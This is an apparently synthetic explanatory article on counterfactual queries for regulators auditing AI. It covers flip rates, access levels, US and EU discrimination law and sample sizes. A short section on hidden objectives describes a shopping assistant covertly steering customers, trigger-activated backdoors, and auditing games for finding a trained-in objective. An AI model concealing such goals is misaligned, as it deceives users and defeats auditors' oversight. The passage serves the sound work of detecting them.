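# Counterfactual query access for regulators auditing deployed AI

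## What a counterfactual query is and what auditors use it for

A counterfactual query is a test in which an auditor runs an AI system on two inputs that differ in one chosen respect and compares the outputs. If a lender's software approves a loan application but refuses the same application when only the applicant's race is changed, its decision in that case depended on race. The auditor doesn't need to know how the software works internally, which makes the test attractive to regulators examining a system they don't own. An auditor can prove less with this test than it seems, and how much depends largely on what else the auditor is allowed to see.

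### Auditors and the systems they audit

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an AI audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against criteria fixed in advance. The criteria may come from a statute, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit. An external auditor is independent of the organisation but hired by it, under a contract that usually sets the scope. Cen and Alur reserve the term "third-party" for auditors the organisation does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count auditors as third parties even when the audited company pays them.

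A journalist who tests a product without telling its maker has the same access as any customer. A regulator is also outside the company but may have legal power to demand more. Audits can also be retrospective, examining what a system did, or prospective, examining what it would do in cases that have not arisen. A counterfactual query is prospective even when it starts from an old case file, because the altered version of that case never happened.

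The system under audit usually includes more than a model, the trained component that turns an input into an output. In a hiring pipeline that Cen and Alur describe, software sorts applicants into job categories, passes each category to a different algorithm, produces a score between 0 and 1 for each applicant, and applies a threshold to reach a recommendation. An auditor who tests only one scoring algorithm will miss whatever happens at the sorting step. Systems built on language models have even more components. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists system prompts (standing instructions from the company that runs the service), stores of documents that the system consults, and records of the tools it calls. Filters may also screen inputs and outputs.

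The deployed system is the model together with the prompts, filters, thresholds, data sources and people that produce the decision a person receives. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole system from one part an "abstraction error". They also warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems.

### One field changed

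An input x to the system f can be split into the attribute of interest, a, and everything else, z, so that x = (a, z). The auditor replaces a with another value a′, leaves z unchanged, and compares f(a, z) with f(a′, z).

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, illustrate the idea with loan software that takes an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount, and returns "give loan" or "do not give loan". Race in their example is either green or purple. Suppose, with invented figures, that a green applicant with an income of $42,000 and savings of $6,000 asks for $10,000 and the software approves. The auditor resubmits the form with "purple" in the race field and the software refuses. That pair has flipped. Over many pairs, the auditor can compute a flip rate:

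flip rate = (pairs in which the two decisions differ) ÷ (all pairs tested)

If 130 of 1,000 pairs flip, the rate is 13%. The auditor does not need to know who deserved a loan, only whether the two answers in each pair match.

Comparing approval rates between groups can miss differences in how software treats them. Galhotra and colleagues give an example in which the software approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants who have the most savings. The approval rates are identical, but a green applicant with large savings is sure of a loan, while an otherwise identical purple applicant has a 30% chance. A green applicant with small savings has no chance, while the purple twin still has a 30% chance. If savings follow the same distribution in both groups, the decisions will differ in 42% of these pairs (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3).

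However, if the software in this example makes a new random draw for each submission, two submissions of the same purple application will also get different results 42% of the time, even though race has not changed. This problem does not arise for Galhotra and colleagues, who define software as a fixed function, but it does for language models, which commonly sample their answers. An auditor of such a system has to submit each version of the application repeatedly and compare the success rates.

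The opposite failure matters more for regulators. Suppose the software uses only income and savings, and older applicants have more of both. Changing the age field never changes a decision, so the flip rate for age is zero, but older people still get more loans. Income and savings are proxies, inputs that carry information about an attribute the software doesn't use directly. A zero flip rate therefore shows that the software doesn't use a particular field on the inputs tested, but not that the groups fare equally well.

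The flip rate also depends on the choice of test cases. The rate over every application that the form permits may differ sharply from the rate over a bank's actual customers, so an auditor should report which one they measured.

### Counterfactual explanations and counterfactual fairness

Two other ideas share the word "counterfactual", and the literature does not always keep them apart from the query.

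A counterfactual explanation shows a person what would have reversed a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. Finding an explanation means starting from the desired decision and searching for the smallest change to the input that produces it, whereas an auditor making a query chooses the change and observes the decision. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the designer chooses to measure distance between inputs.

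Counterfactual explanations can expose discrimination but can't rule it out. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average score. The changes for black students included switching race to white, while those for white students left race alone. Someone who read only the white students' explanations might have concluded that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues therefore treat an explanation that changes race as evidence that the model depends on race, but don't treat one that leaves race alone as evidence that it doesn't.

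Explanations are largely meant to give people advice they can act on, and *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) holds that a recommended change should never involve features a person cannot change. A tool built to that rule will leave out race by design, which is a practical problem for auditors, however useful the tool is to a refused applicant.

Counterfactual fairness is a more ambitious notion. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed as well. Formally, for a predictor Ŷ, a protected attribute A (race, say), other observed features X and unobserved background factors U, they require

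P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every alternative value a′. To check this one needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable produces the others. The analyst infers the person's background factors from what is observed, sets A to its new value, and recomputes everything downstream, including the prediction.

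Their car insurance example shows how much this differs from changing one field. An insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes both accidents and a taste for red cars, X. Members of one racial group, A = 1, like red cars more than other people do but drive no worse. In the simplest linear version, X = A + U and Y = U, so a driver with A = 1 and U = 2 has X = 3. Two predictors can be compared for this driver. One uses only the taste for red cars and predicts λX, where λ is positive. The other also uses race, and a standard regression gives X − A.

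| Predictor | Change the race field alone | Change race and what it causes |
|---|---|---|
| λX (ignores race) | 3λ → 3λ, no change | 3λ → 2λ, prediction falls |
| X − A (uses race) | 2 → 3, prediction rises | 2 → 2, no change |

The two tests disagree about both predictors. The insurer that ignores race passes the query even though it overcharges a group for its taste in cars, while the insurer that uses race fails because it corrects for that taste. A regulator who treated every change of output as proof of unfairness would fault the wrong insurer, at least by Kusner and colleagues' standard.

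The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as getting the same loan decision under a different race or gender, with all other attributes held constant. That describes a counterfactual query well, but counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, holds constant only what the protected attribute does not cause.

An auditor needs a causal model to assess counterfactual fairness, and more queries will not supply it. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that for any predictor that gives both groups the same distribution of outcomes, an adversary can construct a causal model that fits the data perfectly and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. A company could likewise construct a causal model that favours its own predictor, so a regulator who alleges counterfactual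 unfairness should expect the company to dispute the regulator's model.

The query avoids that dispute because it requires no theory of the world outside the algorithm. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a person's true features from the values fed into the algorithm. Changing an input value shows cause and effect only inside the technical system. When the auditor replaces "green" with "purple", the applicant's schooling, address and work history stay the same. If the output flips, it depends on the race field for that input. The flip does not show why green and purple people have different incomes or whether the dependence is unlawful.

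"One field" is also not always well defined. A form has a box for sex, but a first name on a CV may suggest sex, ethnicity and age at once, so an auditor who swaps names has to argue about which of these the swap changed.

### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access. The loan example, again with invented figures, shows what each might add.

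| Access | What the auditor gets | What it might show about the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chosen inputs and the resulting outputs | The decision flips when race changes |
| Grey-box | Also some internal signals, such as output probabilities | The approval score drops from 0.71 to 0.53 when race changes, but both clear a cut-off of 0.50, so nothing flips |
| White-box | Weights, internal activations and the ability to retrain the model | The model reconstructs race internally from postcode and name |
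| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | The training data came from a branch with a history of biased lending |

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Outside-the-box access is separate from both, since an auditor may have either the documents or the model without the other. Their example is Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, its ranking formula gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. Someone who read the formula could have questioned that choice before any query revealed its effects.

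Other papers draw the boundaries differently from the table. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access as a scale that runs from the output to the raw score behind it and then through the model's layers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place some retraining under grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve it for deeper levels. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and configuration but not the model's internals, which Casper and colleagues would mostly class as outside-the-box. It also describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator who arrives after an incident.

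Structured access can give an auditor deeper access to a model while the developer keeps the weights. The auditor runs tests through a controlled interface or at a secure site. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access can ever be enough for a serious audit, and the answer depends partly on what the auditor is looking for.

### Known and unknown attributes

An auditor testing for discrimination usually knows which attribute to vary, because the law names race, sex, age and so on. The work is building good pairs and running enough of them. Proxies and combinations of attributes complicate this, but the auditor still knows roughly what to test.

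A hidden objective is a goal or tendency that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose when asked. For example, a shopping assistant might steer customers towards one manufacturer. An auditor who suspects this can swap the brand names in a few hundred otherwise identical requests and count the recommendations. The counterfactual query works as well here as it does for race, but an auditor who did not suspect the steering could run thousands of pairs on race and sex and find nothing.

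Trying changes blindly is a poor substitute for having a specific feature to test. Suppose a request has 30 yes-or-no features that might matter. Varying them one at a time takes 30 changes per request, but if the behaviour appears only under one particular combination of all 30, an auditor may have to search about a billion combinations (2<sup>30</sup>). Real text has far more than 30 features. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that a specific trigger switches on.

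The search is more manageable when inputs have a fixed form. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in models that predict medical outcomes and asked a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to find them through queries alone. Astra could write code to submit arrays of invented patients and read the predicted log-odds, a rescaled probability, but in the main test it could not open the model's files or weights. Astra was given no particular attribute to vary, but it could work systematically through a defined set of inputs, which does not exist for a chatbot that accepts any text.

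When auditors don't know what to vary in a query, other forms of access can help them find out. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game, an exercise in which teams hunt for an objective deliberately trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to queries did not. An auditor who notices an odd theme recurring in the training documents can then use an ordinary pair of queries to test whether varying it changes the model's behaviour.

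## What discrimination law asks, and which queries can answer it

Discrimination law in the United States and Europe distinguishes between treating a person worse because of a protected attribute and applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a group at a disadvantage. American lawyers call the first disparate treatment and the second disparate impact. The rough European equivalents are direct and indirect discrimination. Comparing a system's outputs on two inputs that differ only in race gives good evidence about disparate treatment but poor evidence about disparate impact, which depends on who actually applies and how else those applicants differ.

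### Disparate treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, forbids employers to disadvantage someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court read those words as a "but-for" test, in which a court must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". This is nearly a definition of a counterfactual query. In the earlier case *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way towards an employee of a different race, with everything else the same.

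*Bostock* held that an outcome can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't avoid liability by showing that a weak CV also contributed to a rejection. It also held that Title VII protects individuals rather than groups, so equal success rates for men and women don't excuse a system whose decisions flip in individual pairs. An auditor should therefore report the flip rate as well as the averages.

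It can be hard to say what counts as changing "one thing", even in a simple case. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination. A woman married to a woman would also have lost it, which suggests that sex made no difference. The Court in *Bostock* preferred the first comparison, but which one an auditor makes can depend on how a form is designed. If the form records the sex of both spouses, changing the applicant's sex produces a woman married to a man, and a system that rejects gay applicants will change its decision. If the form has a box for sexual orientation instead, the box stays ticked when the applicant's sex is changed, and the same system will still reject the applicant. Under *Bostock*,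 that second result does not clear the system of sex discrimination.

Disparate treatment also requires intent, though not malice. An employer that knowingly writes sex into its rules is liable even if it means well, as the Supreme Court held in *Johnson Controls* (1991), where a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead. A language model that has learned from its training text to treat certain names differently is harder to classify, since nobody at the company adopted a rule about race. Queries can reveal this pattern but not what the developers intended, as Cen and Alur concede in their case for black-box audits. An investigator would look for evidence of intent in design documents and emails, especially any showing that the company knew about the pattern and kept the system.

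Queries can also test an employer's stated reason for a decision. In many individual cases, the employer offers a lawful reason and the claimant tries to prove that it is a pretext. If a company says it rejected an applicant for having too little experience, but its software accepts the same application when only the race field is changed, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

A claimant under Title VII can also succeed, with limited remedies, by showing that race was a "motivating factor" in a decision the employer would have made anyway. Flip rates are the wrong measure here, because changing the applicant's race would not change the decision. An auditor would need grey-box access to see whether race lowered the applicant's score.

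### Disparate impact

Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the work, and both excluded black applicants disproportionately. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbade such requirements even without discriminatory intent. Congress wrote this kind of liability into the statute in 1991. A claim that reaches trial now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

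1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

To satisfy the first step, claimants must show more than a gap in the workforce. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a case based on the high share of nonwhite workers in a salmon company's cannery jobs and the low share in its other jobs. The claimants had to identify the specific practice responsible, and Congress kept that requirement in 1991. For an automated hiring system, this means showing which component produces the gap, which an auditor can do by querying each component separately. An auditor who can query only the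 whole pipeline may have to rely on a provision of the 1991 Act that lets a court treat a decision process as a single practice when its elements can't be separated for analysis.

To judge whether a gap is large enough to matter, US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often:

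impact ratio = (group's selection rate) ÷ (highest group's selection rate)

A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, but this is a rule of thumb. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. For example, if an employer picks six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but picking one fewer man and one more woman would have made the rates equal. New York City's bias audit law also uses impact ratios.

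### The federal retreat since 2025

Disparate impact remains in the statute, but the federal government now has little wish to enforce it. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argues that the theory pushes organisations into race-conscious policies to balance their outcomes. *Trump’s Executive Order*, a critical account from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, says the order told agencies to deprioritise enforcement and pressed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift existing consent decrees. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the attorney general also had to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws on the subject. In December 2025 the Justice Department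 rescinded disparate-impact provisions in its rules under Title VI, which covers federally funded programmes.

In its June 2026 legal opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, went further and told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. In the Office's view, employers should be liable for unequal effects only where these point to likely intentional discrimination. The Office would let employers satisfy the second step by showing that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Claimants would have to show that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the gap. They would also have to produce specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

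The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Private and state-law claims survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer even if the EEOC does not act. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

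Agencies have nonetheless followed the White House. The federal personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive portions of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected that the rescission would be final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, and other agencies could keep their interpretations. Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported a retreat at the Federal Trade Commission in August. The EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the demographic reports that employers file about their workforces, which would leave auditors with less data on outcomes.

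Several states moved the other way. California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in effect since October 2025, make a company's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim. New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

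### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably on grounds of racial or ethnic origin than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow claimants to compare themselves with a hypothetical person, and a counterfactual query supplies that comparison. Claimants need not prove intent, so a claim is less difficult in Europe when nobody told the language model to use race. Employers and lenders generally can't justify direct discrimination by business need, although there are narrow exceptions, such as genuine occupational requirements.

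Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. The directive sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. The company must prove necessity, whereas an American claimant must prove that a better alternative exists. This difference matters a good deal to an outsider who can't see the company's other candidate models.

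In both kinds of case, the burden of proof shifts to the company once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has been willing to treat an employer's lack of transparency as a reason to shift that burden. In *Danfoss* (1989), it ruled that if workers could not understand a pay system and women showed that they earned less on average, the employer had to prove the system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count towards the presumption. A well-documented set of flipped pairs might shift the burden without access to the model's weights, although the strength of the presumption would depend on how well the pairs represented real decisions.

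European law also treats some criteria as direct discrimination even when changing the protected field in a query would not reveal it. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch employer refused its preferred candidate because she was pregnant. The Court called this direct sex discrimination because only women can become pregnant, and held that the absence of male applicants made no difference. If software rejected every pregnant applicant, a query that changed "female" to "male" but left the pregnancy field alone would return the same decision.

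| Legal question | Comparison to run | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attribute change the decision? (treatment, direct discrimination) | Pairs that differ only in the attribute | In the US, what the company intended |
| Does the system disadvantage a group? (impact, indirect discrimination) | Selection rates over a population like the real applicants | Whether a business need justifies the gap |
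| Would another system do as well with a smaller gap? | The same applicants through both systems, with records of later performance | How people whom the current system rejected would have performed |

### A zero flip rate with unequal outcomes

An invented example shows how much the results of these comparisons can differ. A company uses software to choose trainees from 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The software is given each applicant's test score, from 1 to 100, and postcode, but not their race. It selects northern applicants who score above 30 and southern applicants who score above 70. Scores are evenly spread in both districts and both groups, so it selects 70% of northerners and 30% of southerners. However, 750 members of group A live in the north, compared with 250 of group B.

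| | Selected from the north | Selected from the south | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 525 of 750 | 75 of 250 | 60% |
| Group B | 175 of 250 | 225 of 750 | 40% |

The impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. If the auditor adds a race field to the application and changes its value, the software ignores the field, so the flip rate for race is zero. Both results are correct, because the software treats two people with the same score and postcode identically but selects group A 1.5 times as often as group B.

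The postcode here is a proxy for race. Changing it flips the decision for every applicant who scored between 31 and 70, which is 40% of all applicants, so the auditor can tell that the software relies on it. Queries alone can't show that it is a proxy, because that depends on where the two groups live. A real system may also combine many weak clues to race, such as a school, a hobby and a gap in employment, none of which would look suspicious when tested alone.

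The choice of test population can hide a disparity entirely. If an auditor invents applicants and assigns half of each group to each district, the same software will select 50% of both groups, for an impact ratio of 1.0. This assignment removes the link between race and postcode that caused the disparity. To measure impact, an auditor therefore needs the real applicants or a good model of them, including their race, which a company can't supply if it never collected that data.

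Whether the postcode rule counts as disparate treatment or disparate impact depends on facts outside the software. If managers chose postcodes to keep group B out, the rule is disguised disparate treatment, and the best evidence would be the managers' messages. Otherwise it is a question of disparate impact, and the company might answer that trainees who live in the north have shorter journeys and stay longer. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, that kind of reason might well be enough. Under a stricter reading of business necessity, the company would have to show that postcodes do predict who stays and that staying matters for the job.

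Suppose the company succeeds. An obvious alternative is to ignore postcodes and select everyone who scores above 50. The company would still get 1,000 trainees, now 500 from each group. It would admit 200 southerners who scored between 51 and 70 and drop 200 northerners who scored between 31 and 50. But nobody knows how long those 200 southerners would have stayed, because the company has never hired anyone like them. An outsider could calculate the smaller gap from queries and applicant data, but would struggle to prove that the alternative is equally effective. Claimants with little access would therefore find it hardest to meet the Office's demand for specific evidence of an alternative.

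The company may also hesitate to switch. New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel reads *Ricci* broadly and regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a company takes a legal risk if it chooses a model for its smaller racial gap, and less of one if it drops postcodes because they predict nothing useful.

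### Whether race can change while all else stays fixed

The discussion so far has assumed that it makes sense to change race and hold everything else constant. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that it doesn't.

1. On the counterfactual model, a decision is discriminatory if it would have been different had the person's race been different and nothing else had changed.
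2. This comparison makes sense only if race could change, at least in principle, while the person remained the same in other relevant respects.
3. Race is a social status rather than a bodily trait. It affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others interpret their credentials.
4. Changing someone's race would therefore change other facts relevant to the decision, or what those facts mean.
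5. So there is no isolated effect of race to measure.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that even if experimenters could change a person's race, there would be no clean effect to find. An experimenter might rescue the comparison by reducing race to its outward signs, such as skin colour, but she thinks this makes it hard to explain why discrimination is wrong. An employer who dislikes freckles also reacts to a mark on the skin, yet no legislature has passed a civil rights act to prohibit that.

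The usual answer is that an audit varies the decision-maker's perception of race, not the applicant's race. Kohler-Hausmann replies that perception has the same problem. If two CVs list a high-school diploma and only the name differs, an employer who knows about segregated schooling may read the diplomas differently, so credentials that match on paper may not be equivalent to that employer. She makes a similar point about a man and a woman who attend interviews in identical skirts. Their matching clothes don't settle whether rejecting the man is discriminatory, because that depends on what one thinks workplaces may fairly expect.

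She still accepts that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination. In her view, they are persuasive because most people already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race.

Weinberger accepts that race may be socially constructed but denies that counterfactual tests therefore fail. He borrows Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Putting a cape on a commoner doesn't make the commoner royal, but if people step aside, the experiment has shown that they treat Royals differently. An audit only needs to change a signal to what it would be if the person belonged to the other group, without changing the group itself. Weinberger concedes that such a test can't explain why the treatment is wrong, and that cases involving indirect proxies, such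 as redlining, are more complicated.

For software with a race field, Weinberger's argument seems stronger, because changing the value of that field is a clearly defined operation. If the software gives a diploma less weight when the race field reads "black", that is part of what the query should detect. Kohler-Hausmann's argument has more force when the auditor decides what to hold fixed. An auditor who keeps the postcode the same across a pair of inputs assumes that postcodes are fair grounds for a decision, and no number of queries can justify that assumption.

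### Names and class

Many systems have no race field, so auditors use names, which they must choose carefully. For a 2004 study that sent employers CVs under typically black and typically white names, Bertrand and Mullainathan started with birth certificates, then surveyed people about how they perceived each name. Weinberger recounts that they dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American on the certificates, because respondents did not perceive them that way.

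Names that pass such a check still carry other information. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which typically black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. Researchers often try to remove the influence of these beliefs to isolate race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that such beliefs may be part of perceiving someone as black, so removing their influence may remove some of the effect the researchers set out to measure. They want researchers to state and defend what they count as part of race and what as separate from it, not to abandon empirical tests of discrimination.

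An auditor can partly separate race from class by including names that differ in class within each racial group. If a hiring system marks down working-class white names as heavily as black names of similar status, the result points towards class, which Title VII doesn't protect. If black names score lower than white names at every level of status, class is a poor explanation. If the system infers poverty or a criminal record from a name because it sounds black, the company can't defend the decision as a judgement about class, since the inference depends on race.

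## What theory says about how much queries can prove

Flipped pairs can count as evidence only after someone decides how many flips are too many and what to presume if the results are unclear. Cen and Alur propose treating an AI audit as a hypothesis test, which requires making both decisions at the start.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur express the rule under test as a function g, which takes the system f and returns a number. The system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For a rule that limits the flip rate, the function could be

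g(f) = (flip rate of f) − (highest flip rate the rule allows)

The auditor sees only a sample of pairs and must infer from it whether g(f) is above zero. A hypothesis test starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, which the auditor rejects only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. Cen and Alur describe two possible presumptions.

| Presumption | What the evidence must show | Who must produce it | Result if the evidence is too thin |
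|---|---|---|---|
| The system complies, g(f) ≤ 0 | The flip rate is above the limit | Regulator | The system passes |
| The system does not comply, g(f) > 0 | The flip rate is below the limit | Company | The system fails |

Under the first presumption, a company benefits from giving the auditor as little as possible, while under the second it benefits from offering more data and queries. Cen and Alur compare the choice between these presumptions to the burden of proof in law. European discrimination law in effect uses both, because its burden of proof shifts.

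*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols that let an auditor check a statistical claim about a model without having to trust the owner's figures. The owner runs most of the evaluations behind the claim, and the auditor checks a much smaller number.

According to Cen and Alur, New York City's law on automated hiring tools calls for a "statistically significant" bias audit without naming a null hypothesis. The null is the presumption that a significant result would reject. If the null is that the system complies, an honest audit of a compliant system should usually find no significant result, however much data the employer supplies. Finding none does not confirm compliance, because an audit of, for example, 20 pairs would probably miss a flip rate of 2%.

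A pass can be statistically significant only if the auditor presumes non-compliance and the rule allows some flips. If the limit is 1%, a system that flips exactly 1% of pairs has just under a 5% chance of showing no flips in 299 random pairs, so a sample of 299 with no flips is significant at the usual 5% level. If the limit is zero, the auditor would have to test every possible input.

Finding a violation can be much easier, since one flipped pair is enough if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. The auditor then needs statistics only to estimate how often flips happen or test whether they tend to hurt one group.

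### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose that changing an applicant's race from white to black turns an acceptance into a refusal in 4% of pairs, and a refusal into an acceptance in 2%. The other 94% don't flip. The standard method for such data, McNemar's test, asks whether the two kinds of flip are equally common. If p₁ and p₂ are the two flip rates, the approximate number of pairs needed is

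n = [1.96 √(p₁ + p₂) + 0.842 √(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which means that four out of five such audits would detect a difference of this size. With the figures above,

n = [1.96 √0.06 + 0.842 √0.0596]² ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,175

The auditor would expect about 47 flips against black applicants and 24 in their favour. With 100 pairs, the auditor would expect four and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

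Pairing lets an audit use far fewer queries. Without it, the auditor compares two separate groups of applicants, and differences between the applicants add noise. If the same two-point difference appeared as selection rates of 30% and 28%, detecting it would take about 8,080 applicants in each group, or some 16,000 submissions instead of 2,350. Even with pairing, small effects take many queries to detect. If the flip rates were 3.5% and 2.5%, the difference would be half as large and the audit would need about 4,700 pairs, four times as many.

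McNemar's test also can't replace the flip rate. If 3% of pairs flip in each direction, the test should find no significant difference, although race changed 6% of the decisions.

Cen and Alur warn that testing many criteria, or repeating an audit over time, weakens the audit's guarantees. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a system with no bias has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 20, which in this example increases the number of pairs needed to about 2,240 per test.

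None of these calculations corrects for unrepresentative test cases. To reduce that problem, *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors with access to different populations pool their summary statistics.

### Systems whose answers vary

When a language model samples its answers, an auditor may need many queries to compare success rates over repeated submissions. Suppose the model accepts one version of an application 60% of the time and the other 50% of the time. The auditor would need to submit each version about 390 times to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

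An auditor measuring average bias across many applicants with a fixed number of queries should usually test more applications, with a few repeats of each to measure the model's randomness, rather than repeat each one hundreds of times. New applications average out both the randomness and the differences between cases, while repeats average out only the randomness. For an individual complaint, the auditor should instead repeat that one application many times, because other people's applications can't show whether race affected its outcome.

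Choosing queries carefully can't always reduce the number needed to overcome noise. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers a simple case in which every query returns the same underlying effect plus random noise. Because every query is equally informative in that case, the number needed grows with the variance of the noise divided by the square of the effect, even if the auditor chooses each query in light of earlier answers. An auditor who can read the model's output probabilities may avoid many of the repeated queries.

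Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, build this variation into a general audit procedure. It applies to any rule of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly under inputs x and x′" for a specified set of pairs. One of their examples is a ban on targeting advertisements by sexual orientation, where x and x′ are two users who differ only in that respect. The procedure treats each user's feed as m random draws from a probability distribution:

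1. The auditor runs the algorithm on x and x′ and collects the two feeds.
2. From each feed, the auditor estimates the parameters of the distribution that produced it, θ and θ′.
3. The pair fails if (θ − θ′)<sup>T</sup> I(θ) (θ − θ′) ≥ (2/m) χ²<sub>r</sub>(1 − α).

Here I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how precisely the parameters can be estimated from one item in the feed. The right-hand side is a cut-off that depends on the number of parameters r and the false-alarm rate α that the regulator accepts.

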